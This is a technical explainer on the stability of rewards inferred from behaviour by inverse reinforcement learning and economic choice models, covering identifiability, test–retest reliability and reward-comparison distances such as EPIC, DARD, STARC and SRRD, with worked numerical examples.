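# Stability of inferred rewards across demonstrators, sessions and datasets

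## What is an inferred reward, and what would make one stable?

An inferred reward is an estimate of what a person or animal values, based on the choices they make. Computer scientists infer rewards by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), often so that a robot or program can pursue an aim that nobody can write down. Economists infer them by fitting choice models, usually to predict how people will respond to a new price or tax and whether it will leave them better off. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they independently developed nearly the same mathematics.

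In both traditions, the demonstrator is the person or animal whose behaviour supplies the data. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that assigns each state, action or transition a number for how desirable it is. The estimate is stable if it is much the same when a researcher infers it again from the same demonstrator on another day, from a different demonstrator, or from another dataset.

### States, actions and returns

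A woman cycles to work. Each morning she either turns into the park or follows the main road, where a level crossing closes one morning in five and makes her late. A state is a situation she can be in: at home, in the park, on the road, at the office on time, or at the office late. An action is something she can do in a state. A transition is the step from one state to the next after an action, and it can be random. From the road, she arrives on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2.

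Suppose that each of the two legs of either route gives her a reward of −1, except that the last leg on the road gives −6 when she arrives late. Her return for a morning is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor, here 0.9 per step. The park's return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The last leg on the road gives an average reward of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−6) = −2, so the road's expected return is −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8. A policy gives the probability that she takes each action in each state. Her optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return, is to ride through the park every day.

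### From choices back to rewards

IRL runs this calculation in reverse: the researcher sees the rides and looks for the rewards. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for a demonstrator who behaves optimally. Real people are less tidy. If the cyclist takes the main road even once, no reward that ranks the park strictly higher can explain her under that assumption, so later methods allow for inconsistency. The usual choice rule, the softmax, makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

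$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for that action plus the discounted value of what follows, and $\sigma$ controls how random the choices are. If the cyclist's park route is worth −1.9 and her other route −2.8, then with $\sigma = 1$ she takes the park route on about 71% of mornings. That share approaches 100% as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero and 50% as $\sigma$ grows. The scale, $1/\sigma$, measures how consistently she picks the option she values more. Choices alone do not separate the scale from the overall size of the rewards, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) follows the common practice of setting $\sigma$ to 1.

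The softmax rule can be derived from maximum-entropy IRL, which Rawat and Rust trace to work by Ziebart and colleagues. This method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes in traffic or late arrivals. The researcher adds up the features along the demonstrator's actual trajectories, discounting later ones. Many policies would produce the same totals on average, so the method selects the one with the greatest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond what the data require. The solution is the softmax, and the feature weights are the multipliers that enforce the match with the demonstrator's totals.

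To fit the weights, a program starts with a guess and works backwards in time to compute $Q$. It then works forwards to predict how much of each feature a person with those weights would collect. If the demonstrator collected more of a feature than predicted, the program raises that feature's weight. It repeats these steps until the predicted and observed totals agree. The resulting weights are the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning that they make the observed choices most probable. Ziebart and colleagues fitted such a model to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back. A much larger application, to Google Maps, used 110 million trips and a reward with 360 million parameters.

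Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the cyclist always does what is best for her, but she knows things the researcher does not, such as the direction of the wind. The researcher represents this private knowledge as a random amount added to the value of each action. If those amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her choices look exactly like a softmax to an outsider. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that, with matching units for the noise, both models give the same policy and the same probabilities for whole trajectories. A record of her rides, however long, therefore could not show whether she had hidden reasons for her choices.

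A more important limit is that a researcher can recover only the difference in value between the two routes, 0.9, from the figure of 71%. A second cyclist might not mind being late, so that her reward for the last leg on the road is always −1, and might enjoy the park enough that her reward for its last leg is 0. Her routes would be worth −1 and −1.9. The gap is again 0.9, so she would ride exactly as the first cyclist does. The two would behave differently only if the town replaced the crossing with a bridge. The first would then split her mornings evenly between the routes, while the second would ride as before. Rawat and Rust show more generally that behaviour identifies only differences in $Q$, so a family of rewards fits it equally well. These rewards differ by potential shaping, a discounted difference of numbers attached to states, and can predict different behaviour once the environment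 changes.

### Choice experiments

When nobody can yet buy or visit something, researchers often ask people about their preferences instead of observing their behaviour. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents pick one of a few options described by the same attributes at different levels, then repeat this with new combinations. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, asked people in central Germany to choose five times among three programmes for building wind farms in their region, with each programme described by five attributes. Programme A was the default, at no extra cost. Programmes B and C restricted wind power in at least one respect, for instance by keeping the farms smaller.

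The analyst gives every attribute a taste weight, adds up weight times level to get the value $v_j$ of option $j$, and supposes that people choose by the multinomial logit rule:

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(v_j)}{\sum_k \exp(v_k)}$$

In a made-up example with two options, small farms have a weight of 0.6 relative to large ones, and each euro of surcharge has a weight of −0.3. Small farms at a surcharge of one euro then have a value of 0.3, against 0 for large farms at no charge, and about 57% of choices should go to the small farms. At two euros the values are equal and the choices split evenly. Two euros is therefore the willingness to pay (WTP) for small farms, which is the taste weight of the attribute divided by the size of the weight on price.

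This is the same softmax, with options in place of actions. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that a dynamic model becomes the ordinary logit when the discount factor is zero, so that nothing after the present choice counts. Both methods estimate weights from choices, and both must assume a choice rule to do so.

IRL requires more assumptions, because its demonstrators look ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated street. The standard method treats them as weighing all future steps. Allowing for shorter foresight that varied with the situation raised the share of held-out actions predicted correctly from 0.549 to 0.647. The same behaviour can come from one reward with long planning or a different reward with short planning, so the analyst has to decide how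 people plan before inferring what they want.

### Why researchers look for agreement

Checking an estimate of the cyclist's reward would be easy if the real reward were known. Computer scientists know it when they write the reward themselves for a benchmark. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) observes that a comparison with the truth is rarely possible elsewhere. Asking people may not help, since they may be unable to say what they value in a complicated task. Predicting more rides on the same streets is not enough either, because the rewards of both cyclists would pass that test.

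A researcher can still infer the reward again and check whether the result is the same. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a distance between rewards to group those produced by different techniques or datasets. They argue that a larger group is more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at a similar result. This reasoning holds only if the methods don't share a mistake. There are also several ways to repeat the inference, each with its own assumption about what has stayed the same.

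The most familiar kind of repetition tests the same person twice. Liebe and colleagues gave the same respondents the same choices eleven months apart. This comparison assumes that neither people's values nor the way they turn them into choices has changed in between. Respondents may remember and repeat their answers after a short gap, which exaggerates stability, while the economy or their attitudes may change over a long one. IRL usually assumes constancy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even the earlier work that models human uncertainty and error treats a person's policy as fixed over time. A cyclist who is still learning when the crossing closes violates this assumption, because her rides change while her dislike of being late does not.

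A change between sessions can also be real but short-lived. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, healthy volunteers did the same tasks twice with no treatment in between. The paper does not attribute all the variation within a person to measurement error, because someone may have been more tired, and less willing to make an effort, on the second visit.

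When rewards are compared across different people, their values can vary, but their options, their beliefs about the consequences and how far ahead they plan must stay the same. Beliefs are the easiest of these to get wrong. If one cyclist thinks the crossing closes every other morning and another thinks it hardly ever does, they will take different routes even if they dislike being late equally. Economists often assume that everyone's beliefs match the real probabilities, which here would make a difference in belief look like a difference in values. Even when the assumptions about options, beliefs and planning hold, inferred rewards may differ because people value different things (heterogeneity), not necessarily because the estimates are defective.

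Some surveys question different people at different times. Liebe and colleagues describe an earlier study of water quality that surveyed 506 people in 2007 and a separate sample of 410 in 2008. This design can show whether a population's average preferences have stayed stable, but not whether any one respondent would answer the same way twice.

Finally, a researcher can keep the same demonstrators and change the dataset. The smallest such change is to split one person's choices into random halves and fit each half separately. Because the person and the day are the same, any difference between the two fits is estimation noise. A larger change is to use another street map or another task, which requires assuming that what people value carries over from one setting to the other. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* distinguishes between stability over time and across tasks for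 estimates of how people explore unfamiliar options. An estimate must be stable over time to serve as a measuring instrument, and it must correlate across tasks to be treated as more than a by-product of one task.

Data from a changed environment can help identify the reward as well as check an earlier answer. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities are enough to determine a reward up to a constant. For the cyclists, the bridge would supply the second environment.

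### How to put a number on it

Suppose that a researcher estimates one taste weight for each person in a large group. Each estimate consists of the person's true weight plus some error. "True" in this context means the value around which repeated estimates would settle. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the standard definition of reliability:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

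If the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 across people and the error also has a standard deviation of 0.5, both variances are 0.25 and the reliability is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from differences between people and half from error. Collecting about four times as many choices from each person would roughly halve the error's standard deviation, to 0.25, and raise the reliability to 0.8.

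Reliability depends on the group as well as the method. If the error stays at 0.5 but the people resemble one another more, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the reliability drops to 0.2, although each person's estimate is as precise as before. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, found this effect in laboratory tasks that students did twice, three weeks apart. In one, students reported the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. Their reaction times when all the arrows agreed had a typical error of 24 milliseconds and a reliability of 0.74. The slowdown caused by conflicting arrows had a smaller error, 15 milliseconds, but a reliability of only 0.40, because students differed so little in how much they slowed down. A low reliability can therefore mean noisy estimates or similar people, and a reader needs the size of the error to tell which.

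Most retest studies report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance in estimates that comes from lasting differences between people. Hedge and colleagues use a version with one more term at the bottom, for shifts that affect everybody between sessions:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{error variance} + \text{variance between sessions}}$$

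If every weight in the example rises by 0.5 at the second session, the variance between sessions is 0.125, and the ICC falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A version of the ICC that measures only consistency, meaning whether people keep their places relative to one another, stays at 0.5. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both because a gap between them indicates a systematic shift.

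The verbal labels for these numbers are less dependable. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) calls an ICC from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate and reserves "good" for higher values. Hedge and colleagues call 0.6 good, so an ICC of 0.65 could be called moderate or good depending on the paper.

Low reliability also limits how well an estimate can predict other measures. The observed correlation between two measures equals their true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a taste weight has a reliability of 0.5, its expected correlation with an outside criterion, such as what people later pay for a quieter street, is at most √0.5, or about 0.71, even if the criterion is free of error and the true correlation is perfect. If the criterion's reliability is also 0.5, the maximum drops to 0.5. *Reliability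 of individual differences in distractor suppression driven by statistical learning* gives a real example, in which reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.68 limit the correlation to 0.42. A weak correlation with later behaviour may therefore reflect noise in the estimates rather than a reward that has little influence on behaviour.

An estimate of a person's reward can be reliable, meaning that it comes out the same when repeated, without being valid, meaning that it captures what the person values. An analyst who leaves lateness out of the list of features will infer that the first cyclist loves parks, and will reach the same wrong conclusion next month. Real measures may have a similar problem. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* found fair to good retest reliability for several measures of how people respond to rewards, but little evidence that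 measures from different tasks were related to one another, even when they were supposed to measure similar things.

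## How can two rewards be compared when many rewards explain the same behaviour?

Behaviour fixes only part of a reward, so two rewards can assign very different values to the same transitions and still lead to the same choices. This is a problem for the obvious way to measure how well two rewards agree, which is to correlate those values. A researcher might do this with one reward inferred from a cyclist's rides in March and another from her rides in April. Kim and colleagues do it with the raw rewards that two versions of their estimator produce for each participant.

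### Changes that leave the ordering of policies alone

The simplest such change is positive rescaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Every policy's expected return is multiplied by that number too, so the policies keep their order. Subtracting one reward from another is therefore a poor way to measure how much they disagree. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, note that a reward and a large multiple of it can be far apart in Euclidean distance even though they rank all policies identically. A very small reward is close to its negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders.

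Potential shaping attaches a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and adds a discounted difference of potentials to each reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Along a trajectory, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and the second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the $\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel, as do the matching terms at every later step. On a long trajectory only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ordering doesn't change. Softmax choices stay the same too, because shaping lowers $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in state $s$. Adding a constant to all rewards is a special case in which every state has the same potential. Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng,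 Harada and Russell that any other additive change will alter the optimal policies for some reward in some environment.

This problem barely affects choice models. Their discount factor is zero, so shaping adds the same amount to every option in a choice set and leaves the logit probabilities unchanged. Dividing by the weight on price removes the only remaining ambiguity, the scale of the reward. The resulting willingness to pay can be compared between two fits, unlike raw IRL rewards.

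The last change, which Skalse and colleagues call $S'$-redistribution, alters the rewards for different outcomes of the same action while keeping their average. Expected returns depend only on that average, so the ordering of policies does not change. In the earlier example, the first cyclist minds being late and the second does not. Shaping the first cyclist's reward with a potential of −0.9 at home, −1 in the park and on the road, and 0 at the office raises the reward for the last leg through the park from −1 to 0. The reward for the last leg on the road becomes 0 when she is on time and −5 when she is late, which averages 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. Replacing both of these road rewards with −1 gives exactly the second cyclist's reward.

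That replacement is harmless only while the crossing closes one morning in five, so the two cyclists would ride differently if a bridge were built. Shaping and rescaling preserve the ordering of policies in every environment, but whether $S'$-redistribution does so depends on the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues report from earlier work that, in a fixed environment, two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of rescaling, shaping and $S'$-redistribution.

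### How badly a raw correlation can mislead

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. The reward is 1 for any transition into B and 0 otherwise. This reward is then shaped with a potential of 0 at A and −10 at B.

| | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaping term | 0 | −9 | 10 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | −8 | 10 | 2 |

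Someone who starts in B and stays there earns a return of 10 under the original reward and 20 under the shaped reward. If she moves to A and stays there, she earns 0 and 10 respectively. Staying in B is better by 10 under both rewards, but the correlation between the two rows of rewards is about −0.62, which would lead a reader to conclude that they favour different behaviour.

Comparing feature weights is no more reliable. Suppose an analyst uses two features, "arrives in B" and "departs from B". The original reward has weights of 1 and 0, and the shaped one has −8 and 10. A person with the original reward seems to like arriving in B and a person with the shaped one seems to dislike it, although they would behave identically.

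Opposite rewards can also look similar. The exact negative of the original reward rewards avoiding B. If both rewards are shaped with the same potential, the lists become (0, −8, 10, 2) and (0, −10, 10, 0), and their correlation is 0.99. An estimator that tends to add similar shaping to everyone's reward could therefore make people with opposite aims look alike.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

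Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to avoid both errors. Its first step is canonicalisation, which maps all rewards that differ only by shaping to one representative:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions that the analyst draws independently at random. The formula starts with the reward for a transition, subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$, adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$, and subtracts the discounted average reward over all states and actions. If shaping has lowered the rewards for leaving $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, it has lowered their average by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. Adding the discounted average for leaving $s'$ cancels the potential of $s'$ in the same way, and the last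 term removes any constant.

In the two-state world with uniform random draws, the shaped reward averages −4 for leaving A, 6 for leaving B and 1 overall. The transition from A to B therefore becomes −8 + 0.9 × 6 − (−4) − 0.9 × 1 = 0.5, and the four transitions together become (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The original reward has an average of 0.5 for leaving A, for leaving B and overall, and it gives the same four numbers.

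The second step turns the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards into a distance, the Pearson distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A correlation ignores positive rescaling, so nothing more is necessary. For the two-state rewards $\rho$ is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0.

The distance runs from 0 to 1. Uncorrelated rewards score about 0.71, and only exact opposites reach 1. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured the distance between rewards that a language model wrote for simulated robots and the benchmark's own rewards. Random rewards scored 0.65 on one set of tasks and 0.74 on another. On the first set, three methods of writing rewards scored about 0.2 and a fourth scored about 0.3, which correspond to correlations of 0.92 and 0.82.

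EPIC also distinguishes between rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment but not in another. Gleave and colleagues compared two such rewards on a small grid, one of which included a steep penalty for falling off a cliff, and found an EPIC distance of 0.27 between them. Both rewards have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, the penalty makes a detour worthwhile.

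A simpler method correlates the returns of whole episodes, since shaping nearly cancels out over an episode. It works if every episode starts in the same state. Otherwise the starting potentials remain, as in the two-state world, where every return from B rises by 10 and every return from A is unchanged. In a task with random starting positions, Gleave and colleagues found that this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. Searching for the closest pair of equivalent rewards gave 0.58 because the search was inexact, and the full set of comparisons took 31 hours. EPIC gave distances below 0.001 between equivalent rewards.

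### DARD: keep to transitions that can happen

EPIC's averages include transitions between any two states, even impossible ones. For the cyclist, they include the reward for jumping from the office straight back into the park. This causes no problem when a programmer has written the reward as a formula, but an inferred reward is dependable only near the transitions in its data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that its values elsewhere are close to arbitrary. Their example of an impossible transition is a home robot teleporting across a room.

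Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's outline but draws next states from a model of the environment:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Now $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is a state that can follow $s'$. The potentials still cancel, and the last step is again to compute the Pearson distance.

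To test the idea, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that equalled a shaped version of the true reward on every possible transition and random noise on impossible ones. In a simulation of a ball dodging other balls, EPIC put this reward 0.64 from the true one, almost as far as an unrelated reward, while DARD gave a distance of 0. A neural network that had learned the shaped reward from examples was 0.69 from the true reward by EPIC and 0.03 by DARD. When they also trained the network on the unrealistic transitions that EPIC samples, its EPIC distance fell to 0.01, so the earlier 0.69 had come from gaps in the training data.

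DARD also has weaknesses. When neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps towards a goal, subtracting their average leaves mostly noise. Wulfe and colleagues advise against using DARD in such tasks. The final term also combines a state that follows $s$ with one that follows $s'$, and a direct step between those two may be impossible. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states in a fixed loop and two rewards that are zero on every possible transition. All policies are equally good under either reward, but the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive.

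### STARC: compare how rewards rank policies

Skalse and colleagues propose STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that, unlike EPIC and DARD, removes $S'$-redistribution. To compute a STARC distance, the analyst canonicalises both rewards to remove shaping and $S'$-redistribution, divides each result by its size to remove rescaling, and measures how far apart the two are.

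One way to canonicalise is to fix any policy $\pi$, such as choosing at random, and work out its value $V^\pi(s)$ from each state:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

Here $\tau$ gives the actual transition probabilities. The result is how much the person gains by taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. Because the result is averaged over next states, it no longer depends on how the reward was divided among the outcomes.

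Suppose a cyclist tosses a coin each morning to choose between the park and the road. Under the first cyclist's reward, the routes are worth −1.9 and −2.8, which average −2.35, so the park scores +0.45 and the road −0.45. Under the second cyclist's reward, the routes are worth −1 and −1.9, which give the same scores. The other legs offer no choice and score 0, so the STARC distance is 0. If the town builds the bridge and the analyst uses the new transition probabilities, the first cyclist's scores all become 0, because both routes are now equally good for her. The second cyclist's scores don't change. With Euclidean length for both the division and the measurement, the distance rises to 1, out of a maximum of 2.

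EPIC would give a nonzero distance between the cyclists on today's streets as well, because only one of them loses 5 more for a late arrival. Which answer is more useful depends on the question. Rides on today's streets cannot show how a cyclist's reward divides between arriving on time and arriving late, so two fits to the same cyclist may divide it differently even if her preferences are unchanged. That difference would appear as instability under EPIC but not under STARC. However, a STARC distance of 0 means agreement only for streets where the crossing closes as often as it does now.

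### Rewards known only on a few transitions

All these formulas average over many transitions. An analyst often has reward values only for the transitions in a dataset, which leaves out most of the combinations the averages require. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a grid of 100 squares. Even with a single action, there are 10,000 ways to pair a starting square with a next one, but an agent that moves one square at a time will see fewer than 400 distinct transitions, however long it runs.

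One experiment tested the effect of missing transitions in a world of eight states where every reward was 1 plus random shaping, so correct canonicalisation should always return 0. EPIC returned 0 when all transitions were available. With a third of them missing, its results had a standard deviation of 2.84 over 1,000 simulations, which rose to 7.36 with about 77% missing. The sample version of the formula divides by the number of transitions in the full set, so when some are missing, the averages are wrong and the potentials no longer cancel.

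Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) starts by averaging only over next states that occur in the data. Let $S_1$ be the states that follow $s'$, $S_2$ those that follow $s$ (leaving out final states), $S_3$ all the states from which a recorded transition starts, and $S_4$ the states that follow those. The first three averages resemble EPIC's, but because these groups of states differ, some shaping remains:

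$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^2\Phi(S_1) - \gamma\Phi(S_2) + \gamma\Phi(S_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(S_4)\big]$$

Four more averages cancel it. They use the states that follow $S_1$, called $S_5$, and those that follow $S_2$, called $S_6$. With $m(X,Y)$ for the average reward of a step from $X$ to $Y$, the canonical reward is

$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = {} & R(s,a,s') - m(s,S_2) + \gamma\big[m(s',S_1) - m(S_3,S_4) - m(S_2,S_6)\big] \\ & + \gamma^2 m(S_1,S_5) + \gamma\, m(S_3,S_6) - \gamma^2 m(S_4,S_5) \end{aligned}$$

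Most of these averages cover steps that the data contain. The last two can also include steps missing from the data, because $S_6$ need not follow $S_3$ and $S_5$ need not follow $S_4$, but they always include some recorded steps. Assuming that only such mismatched steps are missing, Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the leftover shaping relative to the size of the canonical reward. This bound is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's.

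They also tested a task closely related to stability. They generated behaviour from several artificial agents, inferred many rewards from each agent's trajectories, and used a program to identify the agent behind a new reward by finding the most similar labelled rewards. On a grid, with rewards from maximum-entropy IRL, the program was right 57.4% of the time using raw correlations, 57.5% with EPIC, 68.9% with DARD and 70.0% with SRRD. The gain was often smaller. With adversarial IRL, which is designed to limit unwanted shaping, accuracy in the video game StarCraft II was 75.1% with raw correlations and 77.0% with SRRD. In practice, estimators seem to add much less shaping than the two-state example does, and a raw correlation often retains useful information, but the analyst cannot tell from the correlation alone whether it does in a particular case.

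All these distances require the discount factor, but they differ in what other information they need and in which rewards they count as the same.

| Distance | Information needed | Rewards at distance 0 |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Reward values for any state, action and next state, even impossible ones | Those that differ by shaping and rescaling |
| DARD | A model of the transition probabilities, and reward values on or near possible transitions | Those that differ by shaping and rescaling; nobody has proved that there are no others |
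| STARC | Samples from the environment, and the value of one fixed policy | Those that rank all policies the same way in that environment |
| SRRD | Reward values on the recorded transitions | Those that differ by shaping and rescaling, if no transition in the averages is missing |

### What researchers have used since

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists EPIC, DARD and STARC as the available distances, and studies from 2026 mostly apply EPIC instead of proposing a new distance. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, uses EPIC to check whether rewards from models that interpret images move closer to the true reward after extra training.

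The "EPIC distance" reported in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) is the Pearson distance between raw rewards, without EPIC's averaging. This shortcut is legitimate if both rewards depend only on the state, because the averaging then only subtracts a constant. The shaped reward in the two-state world depends on the states before and after a transition, and the shortcut would give a distance of 0.90 between it and the reward it is equivalent to.

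Some newer measures compare a reward with people's judgements, which sidesteps the need for a second reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), starts with pairs of trajectories for which a person has said which is better. The analyst computes the return of each trajectory under the reward and checks whether the higher return goes to the one the person preferred. As *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines it, the coefficient is

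$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ counts the pairs on which person and reward agree, $Q$ those on which they disagree, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ the pairs that only the reward or only the person leaves tied. It runs from −1 to 1.

Shaping leaves this coefficient unchanged only if both trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. In the two-state world, a pair might have one trajectory that starts in A, moves to B and stays there, and another that starts in B, moves to A and stays there. The original reward gives them returns of 10 and 0, but the shaped reward gives both a return of 10.

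*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares rewards using a range of measures, from a lenient one that requires only that two rewards imply the same best action to a strict one that requires the same reward values. Two rewards can pass the lenient measure and fail the strict one, so saying that they agree means little without saying which measure was used.

### The choice of transitions

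To compute a correlation between two rewards, the analyst has to choose which transitions to include and how much weight to give each. This weighting is called the coverage distribution. Rewards that agree on every included transition can still disagree on all the others.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this. In their maze, a simulated particle has to travel round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward using transitions from three sources. The distance was 0.017 with random movement, which rarely reached the spot, and 0.00005 with an expert that headed straight for the goal and never went near the spot. It was 0.397 with a mixture of expert and random movement, which got round the wall and then strayed from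 the goal. Under random movement, Mirage even appeared closer to the true reward than a reward that a network had learned directly from the true values, whose distance was 0.036. A particle trained on Mirage performed about as badly as one trained on the worst of the learned rewards.

Mirage is deliberately misleading, and the four rewards that Gleave and colleagues obtained from ordinary learning methods were more stable. Each one's distance from the true reward changed by less than a factor of two across the three sources, and their ranking never changed. However, data from human demonstrators resemble the expert's, because people mostly do what they think best and their trajectories cover few of the alternatives they rejected. For example, two rewards that agree on the streets a cyclist usually takes may differ on a street she has never tried.

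Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Plausibility matters because, as the results of Wulfe and colleagues show, an inferred reward can be meaningless outside the data it was inferred from. An analyst comparing several sessions or people should use the same coverage distribution throughout. Otherwise, a change in distance may come from a difference in the transitions rather than in the rewards.

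### The assumed discount factor

Canonicalisation removes shaping only when the analyst uses the same discount factor as the shaping did. If she canonicalises the two-state rewards with 0.5 instead of 0.9, the original reward still becomes (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), but the shaped reward becomes (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5). Their correlation is −1, so the distance between these two equivalent rewards is the greatest possible.

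Nobody knows the right discount factor for human demonstrators, and it may vary from person to person. Nyanhongo and colleagues treated it as unknown and chose the value that best identified the agents in their training data. That works when the analyst knows which rewards ought to be similar. In a study of stability she doesn't know this, and choosing the discount factor that gives the best agreement would assume the stability she is trying to test.

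### Noise in the distance itself

An analyst can compute these distances exactly in a small world. In a large one she has to estimate them from samples, and the estimates can be far off even when the rewards are known perfectly. Skalse and colleagues demonstrated this in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with 11 numbers for its state and 2 for each action. They wrote five rewards by hand and estimated a STARC distance from the true reward to each of the other four. On this scale, equivalent rewards should be 0 apart, unrelated ones about 1.41 and opposites 2.

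| Reward compared with the true one | Expected relation | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | Equivalent | 0.90 |
| Second, less important target added | Similar | 1.26 |
| Random reward | Unrelated | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | Opposite | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, and Skalse and colleagues argue that this is enough for ranking rewards. They suggest that the distances are too large because the estimate sums absolute values, which turns all noise into extra distance. That explains the first row but not the last, where the estimate is below the true value of 2. Random errors in both rewards would explain both rows, because they pull any correlation toward zero, as low reliability does. Converted to correlations, the estimates are about 0.60 for the equivalent reward and −0.46 for the opposite one, where exact calculation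 would give 1 and −1.

This matters more for a study of stability than for ranking. A researcher who compared a person's rewards from two sessions and got 0.90 might conclude that the two rewards had little in common, even though the same procedure gives 0.90 for equivalent rewards. The value for the similar reward in the second row, 1.26, is hardly distinguishable from the value for the random one.

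She can measure this error without knowing anyone's true reward. She shapes one of the inferred rewards with random potentials, then estimates the distance between the original and shaped versions using the same procedure and number of samples. Any result above 0 is error in the distance. This result gives a lower reference point for the distance between two sessions, and random rewards give an upper one, as in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. The lower reference point does not include the variation that comes from fitting the reward again.

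## Should agreement be measured between rewards or between the policies they produce?

A reward distance compares the numbers that two rewards assign to transitions, but a researcher may care more about the policies those rewards produce. Suppose a navigation program plans a cyclist's route using the reward inferred from her rides in March, and her April rides then give a different reward. The practical concern is how much worse the March route scores under the April reward than the best route does. Regret measures this as the return lost under one reward when a policy is chosen using another.

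### Regret between two inferred rewards

Researchers usually compute regret against a reward they know to be true. A stability study has no such reward, so the analyst has to let each inferred reward judge the other's policy. For their experiments, Skalse and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the best and worst possible returns and average the two results:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2)}{J_1(\pi_1) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)} + \frac{J_2(\pi_2) - J_2(\pi_1)}{J_2(\pi_2) - \min_\pi J_2(\pi)}\right]$$

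Here $J_1(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward 1, and $\pi_1$ is the optimal policy for that reward. The result ranges from 0, when each policy is optimal under both rewards, to 1, when each policy is the worst possible under the other reward.

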